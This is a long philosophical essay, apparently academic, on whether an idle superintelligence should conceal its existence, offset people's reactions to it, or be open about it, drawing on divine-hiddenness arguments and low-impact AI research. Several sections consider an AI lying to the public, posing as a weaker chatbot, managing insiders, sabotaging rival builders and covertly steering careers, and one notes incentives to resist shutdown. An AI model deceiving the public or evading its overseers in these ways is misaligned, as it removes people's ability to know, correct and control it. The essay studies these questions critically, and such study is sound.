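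Robert McKim (2001), in *God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action*, questions how much hiding is necessary. He finds it plausible that an intimate and lasting relationship with God would reduce people's moral autonomy, but less plausible that somewhat more evidence than they have now would do any harm. He concludes that autonomy alone does not adequately explain why God is hidden.

### What carries over to a superintelligence

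Murray's argument depends on commands and punishments. A benevolent superintelligence need not issue either, and an idle one doesn't. If people know that it will never punish them, there is no threat for hiding it to reduce. The coercion argument applies only if people suspect that the superintelligence has wishes it might enforce. Some may suspect this, like the members of parliament who drop a law in case it offends the machine. But they are guessing, while Murray's believers think they have been told what God demands.

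Knowing about a great power is also different from facing a threat. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, compares a mugger who passes someone with his gun concealed with one who waves it at him. The gun seems to give both muggers the same power, but only the one who waves it commits the wrong distinctive of coercion. An openly idle superintelligence is somewhere in between, because people know about its power but it doesn't threaten them. Olsen (2016), in *Examining Objections to the Problem of Divine Hiddenness*, observes that Americans know they have a powerful national government, and that few of them resent it for outlawing murder. Knowing that somebody could control them is not enough to turn people into Kant's puppets.

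The argument that Paytas finds in Kant transfers better, although it needs adapting. On his account, people lose the experience of situations in which doing right really seems to require a sacrifice. An idle superintelligence doesn't reward virtue, so it leaves this experience alone, but it could remove the similar experience of doing a task that seems to depend on you. The townspeople who expect rescue from a flood lose that second experience, and so does a mathematician whose question a machine could settle at once. The superintelligence hasn't threatened anyone in either case, so expected rescue and lost purpose are better reasons for concealment than coercion is.

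The comparison with God also shows that ambiguity is very different from secrecy. God's existence is ambiguous in Murray's sense, but billions of people have believed in God, and their belief has shaped laws, calendars, schools and wars. Whether or not God exists, people do not have the options they would have had if nobody had ever thought of God. Epistemic distance may be enough to prevent coercion, but the never-existed baseline requires *k* to be close to zero. A superintelligence could let people argue about whether it existed if it wanted only to avoid coercing them, but to preserve the baseline it would have to prevent even a popular rumour of its existence.

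Lovering's objection has a counterpart too. People who have never heard of the superintelligence cannot decide to do without it, just as Smith cannot decide to do good. They manage their own affairs only because they do not know of an alternative. A defender of concealment can answer that people could not make this decision in the baseline where the superintelligence never existed either. This is correct, but it makes that baseline look less attractive as an ideal of self-government.

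Hiding also limits how much good a superintelligence can do. Paytas uses his reading of Kant to suggest that God might permit suffering because belief in God would come too easily if no suffering seemed unnecessary. A hidden superintelligence would likewise risk revealing itself if it prevented too much harm. If it prevented every plane crash, people would eventually look for the cause. Even if it prevented only half, they might credit a new inspection scheme and spend money copying a scheme that did nothing. To stay hidden, it would have to let people die in accidents it could have stopped. An openly idle superintelligence would let them die as well, but people would know they could ask it for help.

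### Whether the secret would hold

Unlike God, a superintelligence has builders, and a large project would also have suppliers, managers and probably officials who know something about it. Armstrong and Levinstein face a small version of this secrecy problem. They suggest that someone else in the box could produce a message if the AI was off, so that a message alone would not show that the AI was on. They say this might be a real person, and ask in a footnote whether that person should be about to die or "sworn to eternal silence".

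A large organisation is unlikely to keep a superintelligence secret for long, even if each insider is very unlikely to reveal it. Suppose that each insider has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the secret in any year, independently of the others. With 20 insiders, the secret has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 37% chance of lasting fifty. With 500 insiders, its chance of lasting ten years is below 1%. These figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one disclosure may encourage others. The public might also ignore a leak.

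The superintelligence could improve these odds by watching the insiders and persuading them to keep quiet. But it would then no longer be idle, and would mainly be managing the people who know about it. Even if the insiders never talk, learning that the superintelligence exists has already changed their own options. They could also act on what they know. An engineer who expects the secret to come out might sell her shares in a drug company or steer her children away from medicine. Concealment therefore preserves the baseline for most people at best, and it gives the insiders an advantage over them.

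Physical traces are a smaller problem for a superintelligence that does nothing in human affairs, because it has to conceal only a building, its electricity supply and some records. The discussion under *Reduced impact AI* shows how quickly the problem grows with activity. One reader suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year before the inspection putting everything back. The reply was that it would have to reconstruct all the art and engineering of the missing years, create people with false memories, and deal with the light that had already left the Earth, perhaps by surrounding the solar system with mirrors that would also have to be hidden.

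Suspicion is harder to prevent, partly because of the argument for concealment itself. Suppose that people think there is a 30% chance that somebody has built a superintelligence by now. If they think that it would have been noticed with 90% probability, then seeing no sign of it should lower their estimate to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4.1%

But if they are convinced that any superintelligence would be benevolent and would hide perfectly, they expect to see no evidence whether or not one exists, so their estimate stays at 30%. The more widely people accept the case for concealment, the less they can be reassured by seeing no sign of a superintelligence. The defence of God's hiddenness has the same effect, but believers welcome it because they want the lack of evidence to count for less.

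Other builders may also end the secret without discovering it. People who think nobody has built a superintelligence may keep trying to build one. If they succeed and announce it, the public will know about a superintelligence however well the original is hidden. The hidden superintelligence could prevent this by sabotaging their work, but that would take away an option they really had. The baseline excludes such builders only by assumption.

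### When silence becomes lying

Concealment sounds more acceptable if it only means saying nothing. Rea's *Divine Hiddenness, Divine Silence* suggests that silence may just be God's preferred way of interacting with human beings. Silence isn't necessarily hiding, because two people can sit together without speaking, and a superintelligence could likewise stay silent and idle while people knew it existed. It would be hidden only if its silence left people ignorant, which depends on what they ask.

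A company can hide a superintelligence by saying nothing, as long as nobody asks. But suppose a journalist asks 100 companies whether they have built one, and exactly one of them has. If the other 99 truthfully answer no, the company reveals itself by refusing to comment. If nine of the others also refuse on principle, the journalist can narrow the search to ten. She learns nothing only if all 100 refuse. Silence therefore conceals the superintelligence only when companies with nothing to hide are silent too. The company cannot arrange this by itself, so if its competitors answer freely, it has to lie or be found out.

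A company could prepare to hide a superintelligence by refusing to answer any questions about whether it had one, starting years before it did. This would let it avoid lying to journalists, but it would not work with a court or an inspector who could compel an answer.

Lying becomes unavoidable sooner if the superintelligence talks to people. If it answered the public's questions under the name of a much weaker system, it could give only answers that the weaker system could have given. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar arrangement, in which they put a chatbot in the box as an alternative source of messages, and their penalty gives the AI a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly. They intend this to keep the AI's impact low, and their own team would know about it. If the public did not know, the imitation would be a continuous deception, even if every sentence the superintelligence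 produced was true.

A leak would make matters worse. If an engineer tells the truth on television, silence may not stop people from believing her. To keep *k* near zero, somebody has to call her a liar, forge evidence against her or offer a false explanation of what she saw. She loses her reputation and perhaps her career, options she would have kept if the superintelligence had never existed. A defender of secrecy who accepts silence but rejects lying would have to let the secret out at this point. Once concealment depends on lies, the superintelligence probably can no longer claim to defer to the people it deceives.

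### What discovery would do

If the secret comes out after thirty years, knowing about the superintelligence will change people's options anyway, and they will have planned for thirty years as if it didn't exist. A fifty-year-old doctor who would have chosen another career had she known cannot go back and choose again at twenty. If the builders had announced it at the start, her options would still have changed, but she could have planned for that.

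People who discovered the superintelligence would also learn that someone had hidden it from them, and they might reasonably wonder what else it had hidden. Discovery would therefore probably make them doubt more that the machine will stay idle, which would strengthen the knowledge effect. They could ask whether it had caused an election result or a stock market crash thirty years ago. It would be difficult to convince them that it hadn't, since a superintelligence that can conceal its existence can presumably conceal its actions.

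Thirty quiet years could also reassure people, because the superintelligence would have had every opportunity to take over and apparently would not have done so. A newly announced superintelligence would have no such record. If the builders had kept logs that the superintelligence could not alter, people could verify the record, and the discovery might even reduce their fears. Without such logs, they would have to rely on the word of those who had deceived them.

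In the debate about God, Peter van Inwagen argues that if God miraculously revealed himself to everyone, those who did not want to believe in him would feel "sullen resentment". Olsen accepts that this might happen if God appeared suddenly today, and adds that some people might dismiss the event as a hallucination. But he thinks there would be no such problem if every generation had known of God, as Americans have always known of their government. He offers no evidence for this. If he is right, announcing a superintelligence early might avoid the resentment that a late discovery would cause.

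Even a secret that eventually comes out helps the case for concealment, because it preserves people's original options while it lasts. Suppose that people would lose an amount *d* of the options they care about in each year after early disclosure, and a larger amount *d*′ in each year after discovery. Over fifty years, the loss from early disclosure is 50*d*. If the secret comes out in year 30, the loss is 20*d*′, which is smaller as long as discovery is less than 2.5 times as disruptive as disclosure. If it comes out in year 2, the loss is 48*d*′, which is smaller only if discovery is less than about 4% more disruptive. With the 500 insiders of the earlier example, the secret would have less than an even chance of lasting two years.

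The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Over 500 years, a secret that lasts thirty years is better than early disclosure only if its discovery is less than about 6.4% more disruptive than disclosure, assuming the extra disruption never fades. If people eventually recover from the shock of having been deceived, that threshold is higher.

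## The case for counteracting people's reactions

A superintelligence that does not hide could still try to restore the options people lost because they know about it. It would accept that people know (*k* = 1), estimate how far their options now differ from the never-existed baseline, and look for an action *a* that brings them back close to that baseline, so that *O*(1, 1, *a*) ≈ *O*(0, 0, 0).

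The best argument for counteracting people's reactions is that it resembles compensation. If a brewery uses so much water that the wells in the next village run dry, it ought to pay for deeper wells. Paying would not amount to choosing the villagers' future for them, because it would only repair a side effect of the brewery's presence. The young woman who wanted to be a medical researcher is in a similar position. She ignored the news about the superintelligence, but she lost her training programme because it exists and other people heard about it. Keeping the programme open would give back an option she used to have rather than offer her a new one.

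The comparison also makes the baseline look less strange. When courts award damages for an injury, they often ask what the victim would have earned without it. Nobody can observe those earnings, but lawyers and accountants routinely estimate them.

Unlike concealment, counteraction requires no lies and leaves no secret for an insider to leak. The 120 young people who turned away from medical research also don't have to return, as long as the superintelligence attracts enough others to keep the programme going.

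Anyone who wants people to have the options of a world without a superintelligence has a reason to repair the loss, even if the superintelligence isn't at fault. One could argue that it isn't, because the brewery took the water, whereas an idle superintelligence took nothing, and the programme closed because of what 120 people decided.

### How a baseline can reward undoing

Research on the side effects of AI explains why a system that keeps to a baseline might start undoing things. In their 2018 work, Krakovna and colleagues gave a software agent, at every step, a total reward of

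*r* − *βd*

where *r* is what the agent earns for its task, *d* is the distance between the actual state of the world and the baseline state, and *β* sets how heavily that distance counts. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start.

This penalty explains why their agent put the vase back on the conveyor belt. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for saving the vase, then loses 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole but would be broken in the baseline. If 20 such steps remain and the agent leaves the vase alone, it finishes with 10 − 20 = −10 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after two of those steps, it finishes with 8. With a penalty of only 0.1 points per step, putting the vase back still scores higher, at 9.8 points compared with 8. Krakovna and colleagues found that any penalty above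 zero was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

A superintelligence would have the same kind of incentive if it were penalised for every year in which people's options differed from a baseline where it had never existed. It would try to undo the knowledge effect even if nobody asked it to. If the baseline were instead a world where people knew about the superintelligence but it did nothing, it would have nothing to undo, because the training programme closes in that world too.

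In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues treated such offsetting as a fault. They removed it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of with doing nothing from the start. Two years later, largely the same team recommended comparing with doing nothing from the start. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains why with the example of a robot that opens a door to go shopping. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Under the step-by-step comparison, the robot loses points for the future breakage as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so it gains nothing by going back. If the comparison is with doing nothing from the start, the door was never opened and the vase is whole, so the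 robot has a reason to close the door.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* distinguishes the two vase cases by proposing that an agent should undo the means to its task, such as the open door, but not the result the task was for, such as the rescued vase. Available baselines reward both kinds of undoing or neither. Rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays whole could fix this, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Challenges* concludes that offsetting is an unsolved problem, and nobody seems to have solved it since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returned to the step-by-step comparison, partly because that comparison penalises each action only once. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual baseline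 in this field as a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

The knowledge effect includes both kinds of case. The training programme's closure is like the vase in the draught, a by-product that served nobody's purpose, and counteracting it is like closing the door. The dictator who calls off his invasion is more like the vase on the belt, because strict counteraction would give him back the option of invading his neighbours.

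A defender of counteraction will want the superintelligence to repair the programme but not to restore the option the dictator lost. A rule of repairing only losses does not distinguish between these cases, because both are losses. The superintelligence would have to judge which losses deserve repair, and people's options would then depend partly on its judgement.

### What a subsidy would do

In the invented region with 1,000 young people, public knowledge of the superintelligence reduced the number entering medical research from 300 to 180. Suppose the superintelligence now offers a subsidy for research training before the programme closes. Each unit of subsidy attracts 4 people, so it seems to take 30 units to close the gap of 120.

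But people know that the superintelligence is paying the subsidy. Some of them infer that it is steering them towards medicine, and each unit of subsidy keeps away 1 person who would otherwise have entered. The net gain is 3 people per unit, so 30 units bring the total to only 270, and reaching 300 takes 40. If nobody knew where the money came from, 30 units would be enough, so a superintelligence that no longer hid itself would still have a reason to hide its corrections.

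Some of the recruits would otherwise have done something else that matters. Suppose 1 of the 4 people each unit attracts would have become a teacher.

| Career | Never-existed baseline | Known and idle | With 40 units of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| Teaching | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Other work | 500 | 620 | 540 |

The subsidy has restored research but damaged teaching, which was previously unaffected. If the region's teacher-training college needs 170 students to stay open, the subsidy has closed a teaching programme to save a research programme.

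A smaller correction might do better. The programme for researchers needs only 200 entrants, and a correction of 7 units brings the total to 201 while leaving teaching at 193. The young woman then has her option back, and the college survives. Because the baseline is a set of options, a superintelligence doesn't need to restore all 300 of the baseline's entrants. But a programme with one entrant to spare is more fragile than one with 100 to spare, so the smaller correction doesn't restore quite the same option.

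### Whether a known correction can hit its target

In the example, the superintelligence adds 10 units to allow for suspicion. But people might also react to the extra units, and then to the allowance for that reaction, so a correction might never fully offset the reactions of people who know about it.

Economists had the same worry about forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people act on a published forecast and may thereby falsify it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year about election polls, gave a mathematical answer. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets it out as follows. Let *P* be the published prediction and *R*(*P*) the outcome that follows once people have heard it. A correct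 public prediction is a number *P*\* for which

*R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that one exists if *R* is continuous and bounded. Continuous means that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

For example, say a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. When a poll puts her above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses a fifth of a point for every point above 50. If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 58%. If he publishes 58%, she gets 58.4%. If he publishes 58⅓%, she gets exactly that.

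A prediction of this kind must exist for any continuous reaction. The actual share cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so the difference *R*(*P*) − *P* is at least zero when *P* is 0 and at most zero when *P* is 100. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some *P* from 0 to 100, by the intermediate value theorem. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to many quantities at once.

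The same theorem gives a condition under which a superintelligence can restore one total. Let *N*(*u*) be the number of people who enter research when everyone knows that the superintelligence is paying for *u* units. *N* already includes people's reactions to the subsidy and to the allowances made for their reactions. Without a subsidy, *N*(0) = 180. If *N* is continuous and some subsidy raises the number to at least 300, then a subsidy no larger than that one raises it to exactly 300. In practice the result may be off by one or two, because people come in whole numbers. In the example, *N*(*u*) = 180 + 3*u*, which equals 300 at *u* = 40.

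This result is weaker than the one about forecasts. A forecaster only has to find some number that comes true, and the limits of 0% and 100% ensure that there is one. The superintelligence has to hit a particular number that the baseline has fixed in advance, and people's reactions may make that impossible. Suppose that suspicion grows faster than the subsidy, so that *N*(*u*) = 180 + 4*u* − 0.05*u*². The number of researchers then peaks at 260, when *u* is 40, and falls back to 180 by the time *u* is 80. No subsidy raises it to 300, even though the reaction is continuous.

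A different problem arises when the outcome jumps as the prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No single prediction comes true, and a forecaster who keeps predicting the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps are realistic because officials often act on cut-offs. Schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, and the actual chance of graduating jumped at that threshold.

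A subsidy could make *N* jump in the same way. If 35 units were just enough to open a second college with 60 more places, *N* would go from just under 285 to 345, and no subsidy of any size would bring it to 300.

Randomising can get around this in a limited sense. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Similarly, the superintelligence could pay 35 units in one year out of four, chosen at random, and slightly less in the others. The average would be about 300, because ¾ × 285 + ¼ × 345 = 300, but no single year would have 300 researchers. This hardly matters when the alternatives are 285 and 345, but it would matter a great deal if they were 150 and 450, because the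 programme would close in some years and a correct average would not help the students of those years.

Even when the right correction exists, someone has to find it. Palacio-Vera observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole of *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. He also reports Rothschild's 1964 extension, in which farmers plan their harvests around expected prices. The swings in price die away if the public forecasts are perfect, but the price never reaches equilibrium if they are imperfect.

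A superintelligence would presumably predict people's reactions much better than an economist does, but perhaps not perfectly. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that a forecaster should fully allow for a decision-maker's reaction only if the forecaster knows exactly what it will be. Otherwise, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is generally biased. The same applies to the subsidy. If each unit adds either 2 or 4 people with equal probability, paying for 36 units instead of 40 gives the smallest average squared error. A careful superintelligence would therefore deliberately undershoot the baseline, with an expected 288 researchers.

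The superintelligence could also proceed by trial and error. Suppose it assumes 4 recruits per unit and gets 3. It pays for 30 units, finds itself 30 people short, pays for 7.5 more and is then 7.5 people short. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time. If each unit instead brought in 8 people, the first 30 units would bring the total to 420 researchers. The superintelligence would then withdraw all 30 units, returning the total to 180, and the total would keep swinging between the two numbers as long as it used this method.

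*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar boundary for prediction models that engineers keep retraining on the behaviour the models have caused. The quantity *ρ* grows with the strength of people's reactions. Retraining settles on a stable model when *ρ* is below 1, but can fail to do so when *ρ* equals 1. Farina and Perdomo report that with stronger reactions, a single stable model may not exist, or there may be no known efficient way to find it. So counteracting people's reactions is most reliable when they react weakly to being corrected, and they may well react strongly to a superintelligence.

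### More targets than instruments

Restoring several totals at once is harder. The region has two independent targets, 300 researchers and 200 teachers, which together determine the number in other work. With *u* units of subsidy there are 180 + 3*u* researchers and 200 − *u* teachers. Researchers reach their target only at *u* = 40 and teachers only at *u* = 0, so no level of subsidy meets both targets.

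The superintelligence can solve the problem by also subsidising teaching. Suppose each unit of this subsidy adds 3 teachers and draws 1 person out of research. With 45 units for research and 15 for teaching, the region has 180 + 135 − 15 = 300 researchers and 200 − 45 + 45 = 200 teachers. The correction has grown from 40 units to 60, and the superintelligence now subsidises both careers, although teaching needed no help until it intervened.

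In general, as the superintelligence varies a single instrument, the results trace out a line through all the possible combinations of totals, and a line misses almost every point in a plane. With 2 instruments and 1,000 targets, the chance of hitting them all is worse still. Forecasters escape this difficulty because a forecast contains one number for each thing it predicts, so they always have as many numbers to adjust as outcomes to match. (Even they can run into trouble. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.)

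The baseline in which the superintelligence never existed includes levees, laws, treaties and careers, so fully restoring it would take an enormous number of instruments. A superintelligence might have them, since it could write to each student separately or adjust the price of every course. But restoring the baseline more precisely would mean adjusting more of people's lives.

### Who says what the baseline was

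The baseline figure of 300 researchers is the superintelligence's own estimate of a world that never existed. People can't check it by waiting, as they can with a forecast about next year. If the superintelligence preferred a world with 350 researchers, it could report 350.

Compensating for people's reactions is fairly easy to defend when the change is recent. If about 300 people entered research each year before the news of the superintelligence, and 180 did afterwards, independent statisticians can confirm that the gap is roughly 120. The superintelligence could also publish its method, or make only corrections that human experts support.

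This reply weakens with time. After fifty years, there would be 493 entrants if research in the baseline had grown by 1% a year, but only about 180 if it had shrunk by 1% a year, which is the same number as with public knowledge. By then, human experts could not tell the damage from ordinary change and would have to trust the superintelligence's account.

What the superintelligence announces might also influence the result. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If the students are trackers, who enter research when they expect plenty of colleagues, then 300 might enter if the superintelligence announces 300, and 180 might enter if it announces 180.

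*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) studies an AI that answers questions and can influence the world through its answers. A prediction is a fixed point if it still matches the AI's beliefs after the AI has made it. With trackers, both announcements would be fixed points. The superintelligence could restore the baseline without spending anything or saying anything false, but it would have chosen which of two true announcements to make.

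### The same totals with different people

The total can also return to its baseline while the people in it change. With 40 units of subsidy there are 300 researchers again, but 40 of them would have been teachers in the baseline. Even if the subsidy brings back all 120 people who turned away, another 40 who would have done research without a superintelligence now stay out because they dislike its money. Eighty people therefore have different careers than in the baseline, although the number of researchers is the same. Perdomo proves a comparable result for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Such forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation between people.

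The defender can answer that the baseline was meant to preserve options, not to put the same people in the same jobs. The 40 teachers could have stayed in teaching, but they had an extra offer and took it. If the offer was needed to keep the research programme open, this seems a reasonable defence, at least while the teaching college also stays open. But it gives up part of the original aim, which was to avoid adding options as well as removing them.

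Counteraction works less well when knowing about the superintelligence changes people's reasons for doing something. A subsidy can pay the chemist to continue working on her malaria vaccine, but she will still know how quickly the superintelligence could finish it. No payment can give the mathematician back the option of discovering something that nobody could have told her. Counteraction can repair losses caused by a shortage of money or participants, but not losses that come directly from knowing the truth, unless the superintelligence makes people forget it, which would be concealment again.

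### When repair becomes steering

A superintelligence that counteracts people's reactions has to keep watching what they do and pushing it back towards a pattern. If it does this every year in every area of life, it seems to be governing them, which is what the baseline was meant to prevent.

The flood-plain town shows how a superintelligence that counteracts people's reactions can end up doing more and more. The town's levee costs 100 a year, and without a superintelligence the residents would have paid all of it. Once they know about the superintelligence, they expect rescue and pay only 60, so it adds the missing 40. The residents see that it will make up any shortfall, and the next year they pay 20. Eventually they pay nothing and it pays 100. The levee is as high as it would have been in the baseline, and a household can live there safely, but the superintelligence now runs the town's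 flood defences. When it was idle, the residents could only guess that it might rescue them, and it confirmed their guess by making up the shortfall.

A defender can answer that the superintelligence is still only producing the outcome that the baseline determines. But it would then have to restore the dictator's option too, because exempting him would mean choosing for itself which options to restore.

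The answer also assumes that the superintelligence can tell a reaction to its existence from an ordinary change of mind. Suppose the region's parliament votes to close the research programme and spend the money on nurses. Some members vote for this because a superintelligence exists, some because they have always preferred nurses, and most for a mixture of reasons. If the superintelligence keeps the programme open, it overrules the second group along with the first. Even the first group may have thought carefully and decided sensibly, given the world they actually live in.

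A superintelligence could limit the damage by correcting only recent changes. Naiff and Goel suggest a similar compromise for simpler agents, in which the agent compares its plan with doing nothing over a fixed period. Undoing a change within that period is often useful and seldom very harmful. A superintelligence could save the programme in the year when applications fell, but leave it closed if thirty years had passed and the building had become a school. However, it would no longer be aiming at the never-existed baseline, since every change that outlasted the period would become permanent.

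Another way is to let people refuse. A villager can turn down the brewery's money and keep her dry well, and the region could turn down the subsidy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Kosoy that goes further. In it, an agent can hand each decision to a human, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For the region, this would mean asking parliament how many units it wanted, which might be 40, 7 or none. If parliament wanted none, the programme would close and the young woman would lose her option. The superintelligence could save it only by overruling parliament.

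## The case for being open, staying idle and accepting a changed baseline

If the region's parliament turns down the subsidy and the research programme closes, a superintelligence that aims at the never-existed baseline has failed. A defender of openness would say that it was aiming at the wrong baseline. The members of parliament knew the facts when they voted, and so did the 120 young people who chose other work over research. They were running their own lives in the world they live in. On this view, the superintelligence should be open about its existence and stay idle, and the right comparison is *O*(1, 1, 0), the known-and-idle baseline.

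Suppose geologists find a large oil field under a farming town. Before anyone drills, land prices rise and some farmers sell their farms. The townspeople can no longer live in a quiet place that nobody else wants, and some will miss it. But hiding the oil, or paying the farmers to behave as if it weren't there, would not show respect for their judgement. A defender of openness takes the same view of the knowledge effect.

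This view also makes it clearer whom the superintelligence should defer to. If the baseline is a world where people know the superintelligence exists and it stays idle, rather than one where it never existed, the options it should leave alone belong to living people who know the truth and can say what they want.

The young woman who wanted to be a medical researcher is still a difficult case. A defender of openness can tell her only that she lost her option through her neighbours' decisions, as people do in any society. Anyone who thinks the superintelligence owes her more has to explain why her loss differs from that of Wall's farmer.

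### Comparing each act with doing nothing from now on

Low-impact research has a baseline that suits this view. Naiff and Goel call it the future-inaction baseline, and it is the world in which the agent does nothing from the present onwards. If people already know about the agent, their knowledge is part of the present, so the baseline includes it. The impact of an act *a* is

*d*(*W*(*a*), *W*(0))

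where *W*(*a*) is the world some years from now if the agent does *a* today and nothing afterwards, *W*(0) is the world at the same date if it does nothing at all, and *d* is the distance between them.

Naiff and Goel point out that this calculation needs only predictions about what an act would cause. A superintelligence that used it would not have to choose a starting year for the baseline, or work out what the region would have been like if nobody had ever expected a superintelligence.

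In the example of the training programme, the two baselines give opposite results.

| What the superintelligence does | Entrants to research | Distance from the never-existed baseline | Distance from the known-and-idle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Pays 40 units of subsidy | 300 | 0 | 120 |

Doing nothing always scores zero under the future-inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives this as one reason for comparing each action with inaction at the same moment.

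The future-inaction baseline protects whatever people have done in response to the news. If the closed college has become a school, turning it back into a college would count as an impact. So would making people forget about the superintelligence, or silencing a newspaper that criticised it. The superintelligence therefore has no reason to hide, or to push people back towards the lives they would otherwise have led.

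But this baseline leaves out the whole knowledge effect and anything the superintelligence has already done. If it broke its promise and swung an election, the winner would soon be in office in both worlds it compares, so it would have no reason to put matters right. Small changes can also add up. Suppose it allows itself any act that changes a country's population by no more than 1%. Seventy 1% increases would roughly double the population (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2), even though each was within the limit.

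A defender of openness could fix the baseline at the date of the announcement, so that every later act by the superintelligence counted. This makes no difference if the superintelligence never acts, but if it does, fixing the baseline there brings back both the imagined history and the incentive to undo old changes.

The comparison can also miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Their solution is to predict both worlds further into the future. Naiff and Goel note that the prediction has to reach far enough. If the superintelligence looked only four years ahead, it would miss the effect of a remark to a minister that brings down her government in five.

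Inaction can also be dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that comparing each step with inaction may make an agent passive just when safety requires it to act. A defender of openness can reply that an idle superintelligence never took control of anything, unlike a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend. But its inaction could still be disastrous for the residents of the flood plain, who stopped paying for their levee because they expected the superintelligence to protect them.

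### Who is responsible for the new starting point

The comparison with the oil field omits an important difference, since nobody put the oil there but people built the superintelligence and announced it, perhaps knowing that fewer people would then want to become doctors. People who wanted options that nobody had designed might complain that the builders at least partly designed these.

The natural reply is that the builders, not the machine, are responsible for the new baseline. Suppose a king's brother expects to inherit the throne until the king has a daughter. He loses his place in line because she was born, but she did nothing to take it from him and doesn't owe it back. A superintelligence likewise did not choose to exist. The reply is weaker if an earlier version of the machine helped to design it or persuaded the company's board to go ahead, because the machine would then share responsibility.

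Innocent people can still have a duty to put things right. Someone who unknowingly inherits a stolen painting, for example, ought to return it. If the builders took options from people without asking, perhaps the superintelligence should give those options back. But the heir can return the painting without disturbing anyone else's plans, whereas the superintelligence would have to work against thousands of people who have since made new plans. It is better to seek redress from the builders. Courts can make them pay damages and parliaments can tax them, and an idle superintelligence leaves people free to do both.

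Responsibility for what people do with true information depends partly on why it was disclosed. If a doctor tells a patient that he has five years to live and he leaves his job, the decision is his. But suppose the doctor owns a rival firm and broke the news on the day when the patient's resignation would do his employer the most damage. Everything she said was true, but that doesn't clear her, because she used it to bring about a result she wanted.

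A superintelligence easily passes this test if it stays silent while its builders announce its existence. The builders would fail it if they had sold their shares in drug companies the day before the announcement. If the superintelligence revealed itself against the builders' wishes, it would need a better reason than liking what people would do as a result.

### How and when people find out

Even an announcer with good motives has to choose the words and the date. One announcement might begin with the diseases that the machine could cure, and another with the governments that it could overthrow. Both would promise that it will do neither. Suppose that 180 young people enter medical research after the first announcement, but 230 do so after the second, because it makes them think about security more than medicine. If the training programme needs 200, it would survive only if the announcer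 began with governments. The date matters too, because if the news came a week after students had enrolled, the programme would have another year to find applicants.

There are therefore many known-and-idle baselines, one for each way of announcing the superintelligence. An announcer who could predict their effects could choose among them, like Armstrong's valet, who knows that the photographs on top will decide the inheritance. Publishing only the technical records would not avoid this problem, since most people would learn what the records meant from whoever explained them first.

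A defender of openness can accept that no disclosure is neutral and still try to prevent anyone from choosing a disclosure for its effects. The builders could ask several disagreeing groups to write their own accounts, publish them all together and pick the date by lot. They could settle this procedure before anyone predicted its effects, and exclude the superintelligence, which could predict them best. The builders would then be like an executor, who carries out a will without deciding who inherits. People's options would depend partly on the draw, but luck would also have affected them without a superintelligence.

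This is a good answer to the charge of steering, although a company with investors and competitors might not want to follow such a procedure, and a leak could prevent it from doing so. It also doesn't solve the problem of false beliefs. The case for openness depends on people responding to the truth, and someone who thinks the machine secretly runs the hospitals is responding to something false. The builders can correct her, but it is much harder to convince her that the superintelligence will stay idle.

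### Why people may not believe the promise

If people were sure the superintelligence would stay idle, most of the knowledge effect would disappear. But a benevolent being's promise not to help is hard to believe, because of what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner would later prefer to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once people have built, the best policy is to protect them. If people knew the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and army engineers then build the levees.

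Some invented figures show how this happens. Living on the plain is worth 30 to the residents, they would lose 100 in a flood if there were no levee, and a levee costs the government 60.

| What residents do | What the government does | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Live elsewhere | Builds no levee | 0 |
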